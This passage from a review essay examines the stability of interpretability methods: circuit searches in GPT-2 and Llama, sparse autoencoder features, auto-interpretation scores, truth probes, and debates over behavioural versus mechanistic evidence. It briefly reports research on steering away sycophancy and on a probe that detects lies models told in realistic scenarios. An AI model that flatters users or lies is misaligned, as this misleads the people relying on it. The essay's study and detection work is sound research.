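| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The middle column is a fairer comparison because the researchers did not paraphrase the agreement task. That task also raises the first two averages in the column of all results, because GPT-2 small's circuit for it had a single edge. The software chose that edge every time, which gave a perfect index of 1.

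These values make the overlap seem smaller than it is. If two circuits of the same size have a Jaccard index of J, each contains a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of the other's edges. Two circuits of 20 edges with an index of 0.67 therefore share 16. Two random sets of 20 edges in GPT-2 small would almost never share even one.

Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did, which is odd because a resampled set should be about as noisy as a new set of the same size. Méloux and colleagues suggest that changes of meaning affect the general mechanism less than sampling noise affects the choice of individual edges. But the datasets may also have differed in other ways. For the basic Llama model on indirect objects, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 66% of the resampled prompts, compared with 15% of the new ones.

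Such high error rates also weaken the evidence, because a circuit that disagrees with the model on two thirds of prompts is a poor account of the behaviour, and we can infer little from its instability about good circuits. The Greater-Than results are more worrying. The two Llama models' circuits disagreed with the full models on only 21% of prompts, yet their average Jaccard indices were 0.42 and 0.33. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index under resampling is above 0.8. GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit, at 0.67, falls below that threshold.

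### Different settings, different circuits

The researchers also kept the prompts the same and changed the search method. They ran the search on the instruction-trained Llama model with seven combinations of settings, then compared each circuit with the median circuit for that task. For indirect objects, the median circuit had 6 edges and another setting gave 9. Their Jaccard index was 0.071, which means that they shared one edge:

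edges in either = 6 + 9 − 1 = 14

Jaccard index = 1/14 ≈ 0.071

For the Greater-Than task, two circuits of 28 and 10 edges shared 3 of their 35 distinct edges, or 0.086. Each agreed with the full model on about 80% of prompts, so two mostly different sets of edges reproduced the behaviour about equally well.

Differences in size account for some of the low values. The index can't be higher than the size of the smaller circuit divided by that of the larger, which is 0.36 for circuits of 10 and 28 edges. In one extreme case from the basic Llama model, one setting gave 7 edges and another gave 448. The index was 0.016, or 7/448, which means that the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, although the index alone would suggest that they had almost nothing in common.

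When the researchers varied several settings together for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than, they got 330 circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them, so the researchers consistently found nearly all of the network unimportant for this task. The edges they found important varied much more, and only four appeared in more than 80% of the circuits, according to the paper's list of frequencies (a caption gives seven).

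Some changes to the settings used to find a circuit also change what is being tested. Replacing an activation with its average value doesn't remove the same information as replacing it with a value from an altered prompt. Adding a little noise to a prompt tests different connections than adding a lot. Two circuits found under different settings can both be right if each is reported with the method used to find it. But they can't both be "the circuit" for Greater-Than, as people often describe such results.

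### Several explanations that fit equally well

More prompts would reduce sampling noise but might not lead to a single answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of a mechanistic account allow only one explanation of a given behaviour. If the tests allow several incompatible explanations, the explanation is non-identifiable.

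The study used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It had learned to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. At least two algorithms do this:

| A | B | Algorithm 1: A or B | Algorithm 1: A and B | Algorithm 2: A but not B | Algorithm 2: B but not A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
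| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Algorithm 1 answers 1 when its first intermediate value is 1 and its second is 0. Algorithm 2 answers 1 when either of its intermediate values is 1. The two algorithms give the same answers but compute different intermediate values, so one might expect the network's activations to show which algorithm it uses.

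The researchers first looked for every part of the network that could compute the right answers on its own, and found 85 such circuits. They then listed the ways of reading each circuit's neurons as logical steps that were consistent with its activations, and found about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that might hold the intermediate values. To test a match, they changed an intermediate value in the algorithm, made the corresponding change in the network, and checked whether both gave the same output. They found 159 ways of assigning the algorithms' steps to neurons that passed every test, with at least one for each algorithm.

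Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions.

The totals exaggerate the problem, because two circuits count as different even if one just has an extra connection that has no effect. A more serious problem is that two different algorithms passed the same causal tests in one network. However, the networks were tiny and had only four basic inputs. A language model handles far more inputs and tasks, which may rule out many of the alternatives. The researchers accept that their results might not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should have to show why.

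Whether it matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to predict or change a model's output may be satisfied with any account that works. Someone who claims that a model uses a particular algorithm needs evidence against the alternatives.

Méloux and colleagues write that the unstable circuits in the later study are consistent with non-identifiability but don't prove it, because some of the variation may come from small samples or approximation errors. A stable result doesn't prove that an explanation is unique either. With enough prompts, a search method that always prefers the same one of several equally good circuits would find that circuit in every resample, giving a Jaccard index of 1.

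### A stable core and a changing edge

An account could still be reliable if its most important parts recur and only the minor ones change. The Jaccard index can't detect this because it weights every edge equally. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits may have a stable core.

*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, reports that 34.5% of edges appeared in at least 90% of repeated circuit searches. The circuits became more alike as the number of images increased, which suggests that much of the instability was sampling noise. Edges that started from attention heads were the least stable, which is a reason to be cautious about accounts that consist entirely of attention heads.

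*CircuitSteer* (2026) found circuits in Google's Gemma-2-2B and used them to construct directions that reduce unwanted behaviour when added to the model's activations. It did this with two random samples of examples.

| Comparison of the two samples | Toxic text | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index of the edges | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Average cosine similarity of the directions | 0.90 | 0.97 |
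| Reduction in the behaviour (mean ± standard deviation) | 0.175 ± 0.011 | 0.073 ± 0.003 |

The edges changed more for sycophancy, but the directions changed less. According to the paper, this is because each direction is an average over many parts of the circuit, so replacing a few edges hardly affects it. This is reassuring for anyone using the direction, but it doesn't make claims about particular edges more reliable. The evidence is also limited to two samples.

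*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) avoids the cut-off by ranking all of a model's edges by importance and comparing the rankings. Sun applied this method to 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2B, defined by the number of digits in each number. The rankings fell into about five families. The model used noticeably different edges when the first number was longer than when the second was, although the order doesn't affect the sum. Its accuracy was sometimes more than 20 points higher when the longer number came first.

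This is a correlation, but it suggests that some of the variation between circuits is not error. If a model solves two kinds of problem differently, an accurate method should find two circuits, and averaging over both kinds would hide the difference.

### Keeping only the edges that recur

Several groups now build repeated searches into the method. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) resamples the prompts and removes unstable edges before constructing the circuit. *CIRCUS* (2026) varies the settings instead of the prompts and sorts edges into core, contingent and noise. Its strictest version keeps only the edges that appear under every setting.

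Anani and colleagues go further and offer a mathematical guarantee. Their method deletes each prompt with probability p, searches for a circuit using the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. An edge enters the certified circuit only if strong statistical evidence indicates that it would appear in more than a fraction τ of such searches.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument. If someone changes r prompts, a search is affected only if at least one of them escapes deletion, which happens in at most a share 1 − pʳ of searches. An edge that started above τ therefore still appears in at least half of them if

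τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 1/2

For indirect objects, p was 0.95 and τ was 0.90. Nine changed prompts could affect at most 37% of searches, leaving the edge with at least 53%. Ten could affect about 40%, which could leave it with just under half. The guarantee therefore covers up to nine changes in a set of 100 prompts.

The paper states that a certified edge would be certified again after such changes, but its proof shows only that the edge would keep a majority. An edge that fell from 91% to 60% would no longer pass the 90% threshold. The guarantee also doesn't apply to changes in the search settings, which produced some of the lowest overlaps in the study by Méloux and colleagues.

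On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's edges (about 4,200), while the standard method needed 30%. The circuits that Méloux and colleagues found for the same task and model usually had about 20 edges, and their outputs differed from the model's on about 11% of resampled prompts. The size of a circuit thus depends heavily on how closely it has to match the model.

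Anani and colleagues also tested whether a search on different data would find the same circuit, and certified circuits generally did better than ordinary ones. But they ran this test on image classifiers, so it is still unclear whether certified circuits in language models are equally stable. Stability also doesn't show that a circuit is correct, since a method could return the same wrong circuit every time.

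### Why a Jaccard index can't be compared with an accuracy spread

A Jaccard index of 0.80 can't be ranked as better or worse than the median accuracy spread of 7.5 points in the results on prompt formats, and the difference in units is only part of the reason.

Opposite changes cancel out in an accuracy score but not in a Jaccard index. In the earlier example of four items and four wordings, the spread in accuracy was zero. But the model answered items 1 and 3 correctly under wording A, and items 1 and 4 under wording C. The Jaccard index for those two sets of correct answers is 1/3.

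The average Jaccard index also covers all pairs of circuits, so unlike the spread, it doesn't tend to grow or shrink as researchers add variations.

Researchers could also calculate a Jaccard index for behaviour, as in the example, but the value expected by chance would be different from that for circuits. Suppose a model scores 90% under each of two wordings, and its errors under one are unrelated to its errors under the other. The index for its correct answers would be about 0.82, while the index for two random 20-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would be close to zero. A value of 0.80 would therefore be slightly worse than chance for the answers but far better than chance for the edges.

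Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model disagree, so it at least has the same units as accuracy. For GPT-2 small on the indirect object identification task, it averaged 11% with resampled prompts and 1% with paraphrased ones. But it measures whether each new circuit reproduces the model's answers, and two circuits can do that equally well without sharing any edges.

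## Features and truth signals read from a model's activations

Circuit researchers try to find which components produce a behaviour. Others study what information the activations carry, for instance whether they differ between true and false sentences. This second group mostly uses probes and sparse autoencoders.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for truth, a researcher gives the model many statements that she has labelled true or false, records the activation at the last token of each, and fits a classifier that predicts the label. The model itself doesn't change. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

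probability that the statement is true = σ(w · (h − μ))

where h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, w is a list of learned weights, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The weights w define a direction in activation space. If true and false statements lie far apart along it, researchers call it a truth direction.

The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement higher than a random false one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. An AUC near 0 means the probe separates the statements well but scores the false ones higher.

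A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations while keeping nearly every f at zero. A set may contain tens of thousands of features, with only a hundred or so active at once. Researchers read the text that activates a feature and try to work out what the feature responds to.

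### The same autoencoder trained twice

Some researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would list all the features a model really uses. If they did, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should produce the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* by training two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same data in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

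Features have no fixed order, so the researchers had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which matches each feature in one set with its own partner in the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible. Each feature has one list of weights for detecting it and another for adding it back, and the researchers ran the pairing separately on each. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is demanding, since the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given feature in Pythia's 768-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of only about 0.15.

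Only 42% of the features were shared (a Jaccard index of 0.27). In Meta's Llama 3 8B, with sets of 131,000 features, 30% were shared (a Jaccard index of 0.18). Most pairs were either very similar or hardly similar at all, so a slightly different cut-off would not change these percentages much. With nine autoencoders, each trained from a different seed, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

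The overlap fell when the autoencoder had more features or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders trained with a penalty on feature activity overlapped more than the newer kind, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features shared, but they used the older, penalty-based design and fewer features.

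Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it predicted its activity well. The feature paired with it in the other autoencoder responded to single characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss features that are as easy to interpret as the ones it finds.

Since the model was the same each time, the disagreement comes from the method. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way of dividing up activation space, but not the only one. Their result also limits what we can conclude from the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. That feature came from a set of 2.1 million, and another autoencoder might not contain an exact counterpart. Its effect on behaviour would still hold, because OpenAI's researchers measured that by adding the feature's direction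 to the model's activations. But the claim that GPT-4o itself uses this particular feature, rather than several narrower ones or a broader one, needs more evidence.

### Descriptions of features and their scores

Nobody can read examples for millions of features, so researchers use language models to do it. One model writes a description of the text that activates a feature, such as "adverbs of frequency". Another model uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other text. The feature's score is the accuracy of these predictions. Many papers use these scores to argue that one design of autoencoder is easier to interpret than another.

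Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, checked whether a feature gets the same score when the procedure changes. They used autoencoders for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and four kinds of score, including simulation and detection. In simulation, the scoring model predicts how active the feature is on each token. In detection, it identifies only which passages activate the feature.

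They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score from run to run, and a value of 0 means that a feature's score on one run gives no information about its score on the next. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly below 0.

| What changed | Simulation, Pythia | Simulation, Apertus | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus |
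|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |

Rewording a description hardly affected the simulation and detection scores, but drawing new examples from the same source made them almost useless for telling features apart. The ten features that ranked highest on either score in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Low agreement between text sources is less worrying, because some features may really respond only to computer code or encyclopaedia articles. But rankings also did not carry over between two general collections of web text.

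The average detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 over five draws, which fits the paper's claim that average scores stay stable and hide this reshuffling. But the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52, so a single draw could give the wrong overall level as well as the wrong ranking.

Van der Ben and colleagues also divided the variance in scores among five sources. The design of the autoencoder accounted for 0% to 15%, depending on the model and the type of score, and procedural choices accounted for the rest. A small difference in scores between two papers could therefore easily come from their procedures. The scores may still be able to detect real differences between designs, because three designs that are equally easy to interpret would give the same result.

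The descriptions seem to have been steadier than their scores. For one Pythia feature, five draws produced nearly identical descriptions, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Much of the instability was in the scoring, as with GPT-4's unreadable code.

### Truth signals and answers under the same changes

Few studies apply the same change to a model's activations and to its answers. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) come closest in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*. They asked whether models give inconsistent answers because they fail to apply what they know or because their knowledge is tied to particular wordings.

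The researchers took true and false statements from four datasets and altered them in five ways. They added typos, inserted stray punctuation, negated the statements, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. Negation reverses whether a statement is true, so they reversed the true/false labels on the negated statements. The other changes were meant to preserve the meaning.

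The researchers then measured how well true and false statements could be separated in ten open models. They used a linear and a non-linear probe, which measure the model's activations, and P(True), which measures its behaviour from its output. For P(True), the prompt contains six worked examples and asks the model to choose between "(A) correct" and "(B) incorrect". The score is the probability of A divided by the combined probability of A and B.

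They trained new probes on each altered dataset instead of reusing the ones trained on the original statements, so a low AUC can't be explained simply by a mismatch between an old probe and the new wording.

To compare different alterations, they calculated the average perplexity of the statements in each dataset. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so it is higher for text to which the model assigns lower probability. They fitted a line through the AUCs and used its slope to measure robustness. A slope of 0 means that the AUC doesn't fall as the text becomes less familiar, and a more negative slope means that it falls faster. These are some of the slopes, with their standard errors, for the simplest dataset, which consists of short factual statements.

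| Model | Linear probe | Non-linear probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 ± 0.00 | −0.07 ± 0.07 | −0.08 ± 0.06 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.49 ± 0.07 | −0.45 ± 0.08 | −0.71 ± 0.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 ± 0.08 | −0.43 ± 0.07 | −0.64 ± 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 ± 0.26 | −1.53 ± 0.34 | −0.37 ± 0.05 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.69 ± 0.11 | −0.68 ± 0.15 | −0.70 ± 0.11 |
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | −0.84 ± 0.14 | −1.37 ± 0.17 | −0.54 ± 0.13 |

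The probes usually became worse at separating true from false statements as the text became less familiar, but not always at the same rate as the model's own answers, measured by P(True). In Llama-3.1-8B the answers declined faster, although the difference from the non-linear probe was less than two standard errors. In Llama-3.1-70B the probes declined much faster. Across all ten models and four datasets, neither was generally more stable, with P(True) declining more steeply in 17 cases and the non-linear probe in 23.

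The paper calls these slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor can't go below −1, and the steepest in the study is −5.30. Comparing methods within a model is therefore safer than comparing models. A method that starts near chance also can't get much worse, so its slope will make it look robust. The researchers left Llama-3.2-1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason.

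Individual alterations also affected the two measures differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, negation left the AUC of both probes unchanged but noticeably lowered the AUC of P(True). The activations still distinguished true from false negated statements, but the model's choice between A and B reflected the difference less well. Translation sharply lowered the non-linear probe's AUC, although it did not make the text less probable.

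Haller and colleagues conclude that brittle knowledge probably plays a key part in brittle benchmark scores. Their results fit this, but some of the decline may have a simpler cause. A statement such as "Indium has the symbol As" is so short that one typo can change what it claims, leaving no right answer for the model to represent. The researchers also chose the best layer for each probe using the original statements and kept that layer for the altered ones. If unfamiliar text takes more layers to process, the signal might appear in a later layer, where the probe would miss it.

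### Truth directions that survive negation

Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed when they added "not" to the statements. They concluded that the probe had learned something that merely correlated with truth in its training data. The best evidence for a more general truth signal came from a later attempt to explain this failure.

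Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer an explanation based on two directions. One, t_G, points from false to true for all statements. The other, t_P, also points towards the true statements when they are affirmative, but towards the false ones when they are negated. They model the activation for a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. For affirmative statements, true and false are separated along t_G + t_P. For negated statements, they are separated along t_G − t_P.

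A probe trained only on affirmative statements will therefore point roughly along t_G + t_P. If the two directions are at right angles, the gap it finds between true and false negated statements is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe also works on negated statements when t_G is longer than t_P. It does no better than chance on them when the two are equally long, and when t_P is longer, it labels true ones false and false ones true.

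Bürger and colleagues then estimated t_G from both kinds of statement. On Llama 3 8B it separated true from false with an AUC of 0.98. It also worked on topics they had left out of training, on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on German translations. They found the same two-direction pattern in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models. A classifier based on these directions detected lies that a model told in realistic scenarios with 94% accuracy, although it was trained only on simple facts.

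The German result seems to conflict with the effect of translation in Haller and colleagues' study. This may be because a native speaker checked the German sentences, whereas Haller and colleagues relied on machine translation. Haller and colleagues also studied different models and languages, so the checking may not fully explain the conflict.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and their results fit the formula well. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. Probes trained on affirmative statements in layers 4 to 10 misclassified nearly all negated statements. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each direction explained about 33%. In the middle layers t_G became dominant, and probes trained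 on affirmative statements classified negated statements well. Whether a researcher finds that truth directions fail on negation can therefore depend on the layer.

The truth direction also depended on the prompt. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement produced a direction almost at right angles to the one found without it. The signal did not carry over to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about whether two cities are in a given country had an AUC of only 0.57 on statements that required counting through a list of five. Poulis and colleagues report that *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had also found weaker generalisation outside simple statements, and they suggest that difficulty is part of the reason.

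There is good evidence that, for simple facts and at suitable layers, a truth direction carries over to new topics and to negated statements. The evidence doesn't support a single direction that marks every true statement in every prompt.

### What a failed probe shows

When a probe trained on one kind of statement fails on another, the model may still distinguish true from false in the second kind. Training a new probe on the second kind can test this. In the counting task, a probe trained on the five-city statements had an AUC of 0.82, so the activations contained most of what the old probe missed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* proposes that such failures depend more on the model than on the type of probe. But within one model, a probe can fail or succeed on negation depending on the layer.

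If the new probe fails too, the evidence against the model is stronger, but it covers only one layer, one token position and one type of classifier. The information may be elsewhere, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

Even when a probe finds information in a model's activations, the model may never use it. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, gave six open models German texts and asked whether a person or an AI had written them. Probes separated the two groups well, but so did simple classifiers that only counted short sequences of words. The probes' success therefore shows that the activations preserve a difference that was already easy to detect in the text. The models' own answers reflected this difference poorly and often ranked the texts in reverse.

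To show that a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations along it and see how the output changes. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) did this for negation, which is a different property from truth. For each of three models, the researchers found a direction using English sentences and applied it in Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. Adding it introduced a negation at least 85.6% of the time, and the reverse intervention removed one at least 88.0% of the time. A single sparse autoencoder feature, also chosen using English, worked nearly as well. An autoencoder can therefore supply a feature that works in languages other than the one used to select it, even if retraining would produce a different set of features.

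Laubrock also compared each base model with its post-trained version, which its developers had trained further to act as an assistant. To measure how well answers or probes separated two groups of texts, he used d′, the distance between the groups' average scores in standard deviations. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers about authorship by an average of 0.34. Probes trained on the base model's activations for the text itself still worked on the post-trained model, and their d′ fell by an average of no more than 0.15 at any layer. But many of these probes were already perfect, which could hide small changes.

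Answers about negated factual statements changed in the opposite direction. Probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training largely corrected their answers. Those base models' answers were consistent with an inability to tell whether a negated statement was true, but their activations were not.

To help locate the changes, Laubrock swapped activations between the base and further-trained versions of two models. From the middle layers onwards, swapping activations at the text being judged had little effect on the authorship answers. Swapping them at the question and answer cue, which follow the text, transferred much or all of the change. Probes at the last token, where the model produces its answer, also carried over less well between versions, losing an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in d′ in the upper third of the network.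 Whether the authorship signal survived post-training therefore depends on where in the prompt the researcher reads it.

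## Whether an explanation can be more stable than the behaviour it explains

In Laubrock's experiments, further training changed the models' answers about authorship more than it changed their activations on the text they were judging. Such results are relevant to a dispute among philosophers about whether researchers should start with what a model does or with what happens inside it.

### The case for starting from behaviour

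In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (draft, May 2026), Friedman and Duede criticise attempts to find beliefs, desires and intentions inside language models. Researchers usually list the features a mental state should have, then look for an internal representation with those features. For beliefs, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four: the representations should mostly be true, fit together, occur across many subjects and help to produce the output. Much of the evidence comes from truth probes.

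Friedman and Duede call these methods "too fragile" for the purpose. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and act on it in court, without believing it. Either state could satisfy much of the list. Acceptance varies with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts, and philosophers use this difference to tell them apart. To find out which state a model is in, a researcher would have to vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what the model does. Similarly, a truth probe may have learned to detect something like "widely believed by experts", which applies to nearly the same sentences as "true".

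Friedman and Duede take their model from neuroscience, where Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that research on neural circuits needs careful study of behaviour. One example they repeat is the weakly electric fish, which senses objects through an electric field and adjusts it when another fish's field interferes. Researchers had studied this response by applying signals to the whole fish. By watching fish hunt, they learned that such signals mostly come from other fish, whereas signals from prey reach only part of the body. When they applied signals to only part of the body, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

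This example shows that researchers need to know an animal's normal behaviour to choose the right stimuli, but not that behavioural measurements are more reliable than neural ones. The same applies to belief and acceptance, because a researcher can also record activations while she varies the stakes. The argument therefore supports testing under more conditions, whether researchers measure outputs or activations. Friedman and Duede themselves want to combine mechanistic tools with behavioural tests.

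They also do not defend regularities that researchers have measured with only one prompt. They regard conversation as a language model's environment, and list four things to vary: the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the available tools, and the earlier conversation. They want severe tests, meaning tests that a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability in question. The first prime-number test of GPT-4 was not severe, because a program that always answered "prime" would have got full marks.

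Friedman and Duede accept that a result from one context may not hold in another. They describe a study by Geng and colleagues in which models stated different opinions and made different choices after debating or reading about a topic. A claim about a model's opinions therefore has to specify what came before the question.

### The case for starting from the inside

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty, that nobody can test a system on every input it might meet. In their view, we can anticipate its responses to new inputs only if we know its functional organisation, meaning its relevant parts and how they work together.

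Their main example of the danger is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. Researchers who examined the network found neurons that respond to both images and text, which explains the mistake and makes similar mistakes with other labels easy to predict.

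The example supports a weaker claim than Kästner and Crook make, because anyone who tried a few labels could have discovered the mistake and predicted more like it without looking inside the model. They also don't show that the researchers predicted the mistake before seeing it. Knowing about the neurons does give a reason to try labels, which is useful when there are too many possible inputs to test them all.

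One successful account explains part of an image classifier called InceptionV1. Researchers worked out how about 50,000 of its parameters detect curves, then set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the same steps. The new network responded to images much as the original did. This is a demanding test, but it covers only one function of one network. According to *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), most of the field's successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. The argument requires knowledge of a whole language model, which nobody has yet. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour, and that an intervention may fail in another model or setting.

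Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a more recent, conditional defence in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*. They point out that two models can behave identically even though one uses a sound method and the other a shortcut that will fail elsewhere. Studying the internals could reveal the difference, but only if the resulting claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Many claims don't meet these conditions. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, and leaves other features equally plausible as the cause.

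They illustrate the last problem with a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires a choice of gender. Suppose that every man in the training data is a doctor and every doctor is a man, and that one neuron makes the model choose the masculine form. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is biased, but if it responds to men, the model may not be. Sentences like those in the training data can't show which is true, so the researcher needs sentences about men who aren't doctors or doctors who aren't men. An account of what a neuron does therefore depends on the range of inputs used to test it, just as a claim about behaviour does.

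### Whether an account inherits the weaknesses of the behaviour

A sceptic might still argue that behaviour must come first, because mechanistic accounts depend on it:

1. Researchers find a circuit by measuring how parts of a model affect a chosen behaviour, using a chosen score.
2. If the behaviour is an artefact of the score or the prompts, the circuit explains an artefact.
3. An account therefore can't be more secure than the behavioural claim it explains.

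The search for a mechanism typically starts with a description of the phenomenon to be explained, as Williams and colleagues note. But the measurement used in the search often differs from the behavioural claim that people quote. For instance, researchers searching for the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small measured the difference between the logits of two names, not how often the model completed the sentence correctly.

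The premise about artefacts conflates two situations. If an apparent behaviour is chance variation in a small sample, there is nothing to explain, and any circuit found for it is spurious too. But a score can also misrepresent a real behaviour. GPT-4's programming score fell sharply in June 2023 because the model had started to put quotation marks around its code. If outsiders had been able to search GPT-4 for the components behind the lower score, they might have found the ones that add the quotation marks. They would have correctly explained something the model does, but mislabelled it as a decline in programming ability. A circuit for an ability that jumps only when answers are scored by exact match could be mislabelled in the same way.

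In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, for inputs from a stated distribution. A new scoring rule doesn't change the activations, so it can't make an explanation less explanatorily faithful, but new inputs can. Explanatory faithfulness is also hard to establish, since Méloux and colleagues found two different algorithms that passed the same causal tests in one tiny network.

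The conclusion is correct in one respect, which is easiest to see in terms of probability. Suppose the account is "these heads make the model prefer the right name in sentences of this kind". It can't be true unless the model does prefer the right name in such sentences, so

P(account) ≤ P(narrow behavioural claim)

However, people usually quote a broader claim, such as "GPT-2 small can identify indirect objects". If we read this as covering all ordinary sentences with an indirect object, it implies the narrow claim and much more, so

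P(broad behavioural claim) ≤ P(narrow behavioural claim)

Neither inequality determines whether the account or the broad claim is more probable. Someone could reasonably give the narrow claim a probability of 0.99, the account 0.8 and the broad claim 0.5. An explanation can therefore be more probable than the general claim about behaviour that people associate with it, but not more probable than the narrow claim describing the exact behaviour it explains.

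Parts of an account may also be true independently of the behaviour. The name mover heads in GPT-2 small copy whichever name they attend to, and researchers tested this separately from the task. That finding would stand even if the model were bad at identifying indirect objects, though there would then be no success for it to explain.

### Accounts that correct the description of the behaviour

The best reply to the sceptic is that a mechanistic account may still hold after researchers abandon the description of the behaviour that prompted it. The account may predict where the behaviour fails, or show that researchers misdescribed the behaviour from the start.

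Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, set up a case in which an explanation could be more stable than the behaviour it explains. They trained 270 small networks to sort strings of parentheses into valid and invalid. Two rules fit the training data equally well. One requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires correct nesting, so no parenthesis can close before it opens. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each parenthesis but is badly nested.

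Most networks fell into two groups, one for each rule. A small third group called a new string valid if it began with an opening parenthesis. That rule would be only 75% accurate on familiar strings (right about all of the valid half and half of the invalid half), so these networks can't have relied on it there. The researchers suspect that the rule was left over from early training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

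The behavioural claim "this network checks whether parentheses are balanced" was therefore wrong for many networks with nearly perfect scores. The researchers could often identify these networks just from their attention patterns on familiar strings. Some networks had attention heads that distinguished positions where the nesting rule was broken from other positions, and these networks usually applied the rule to new strings. This information improved predictions even when the researchers already knew settings such as the number of layers.

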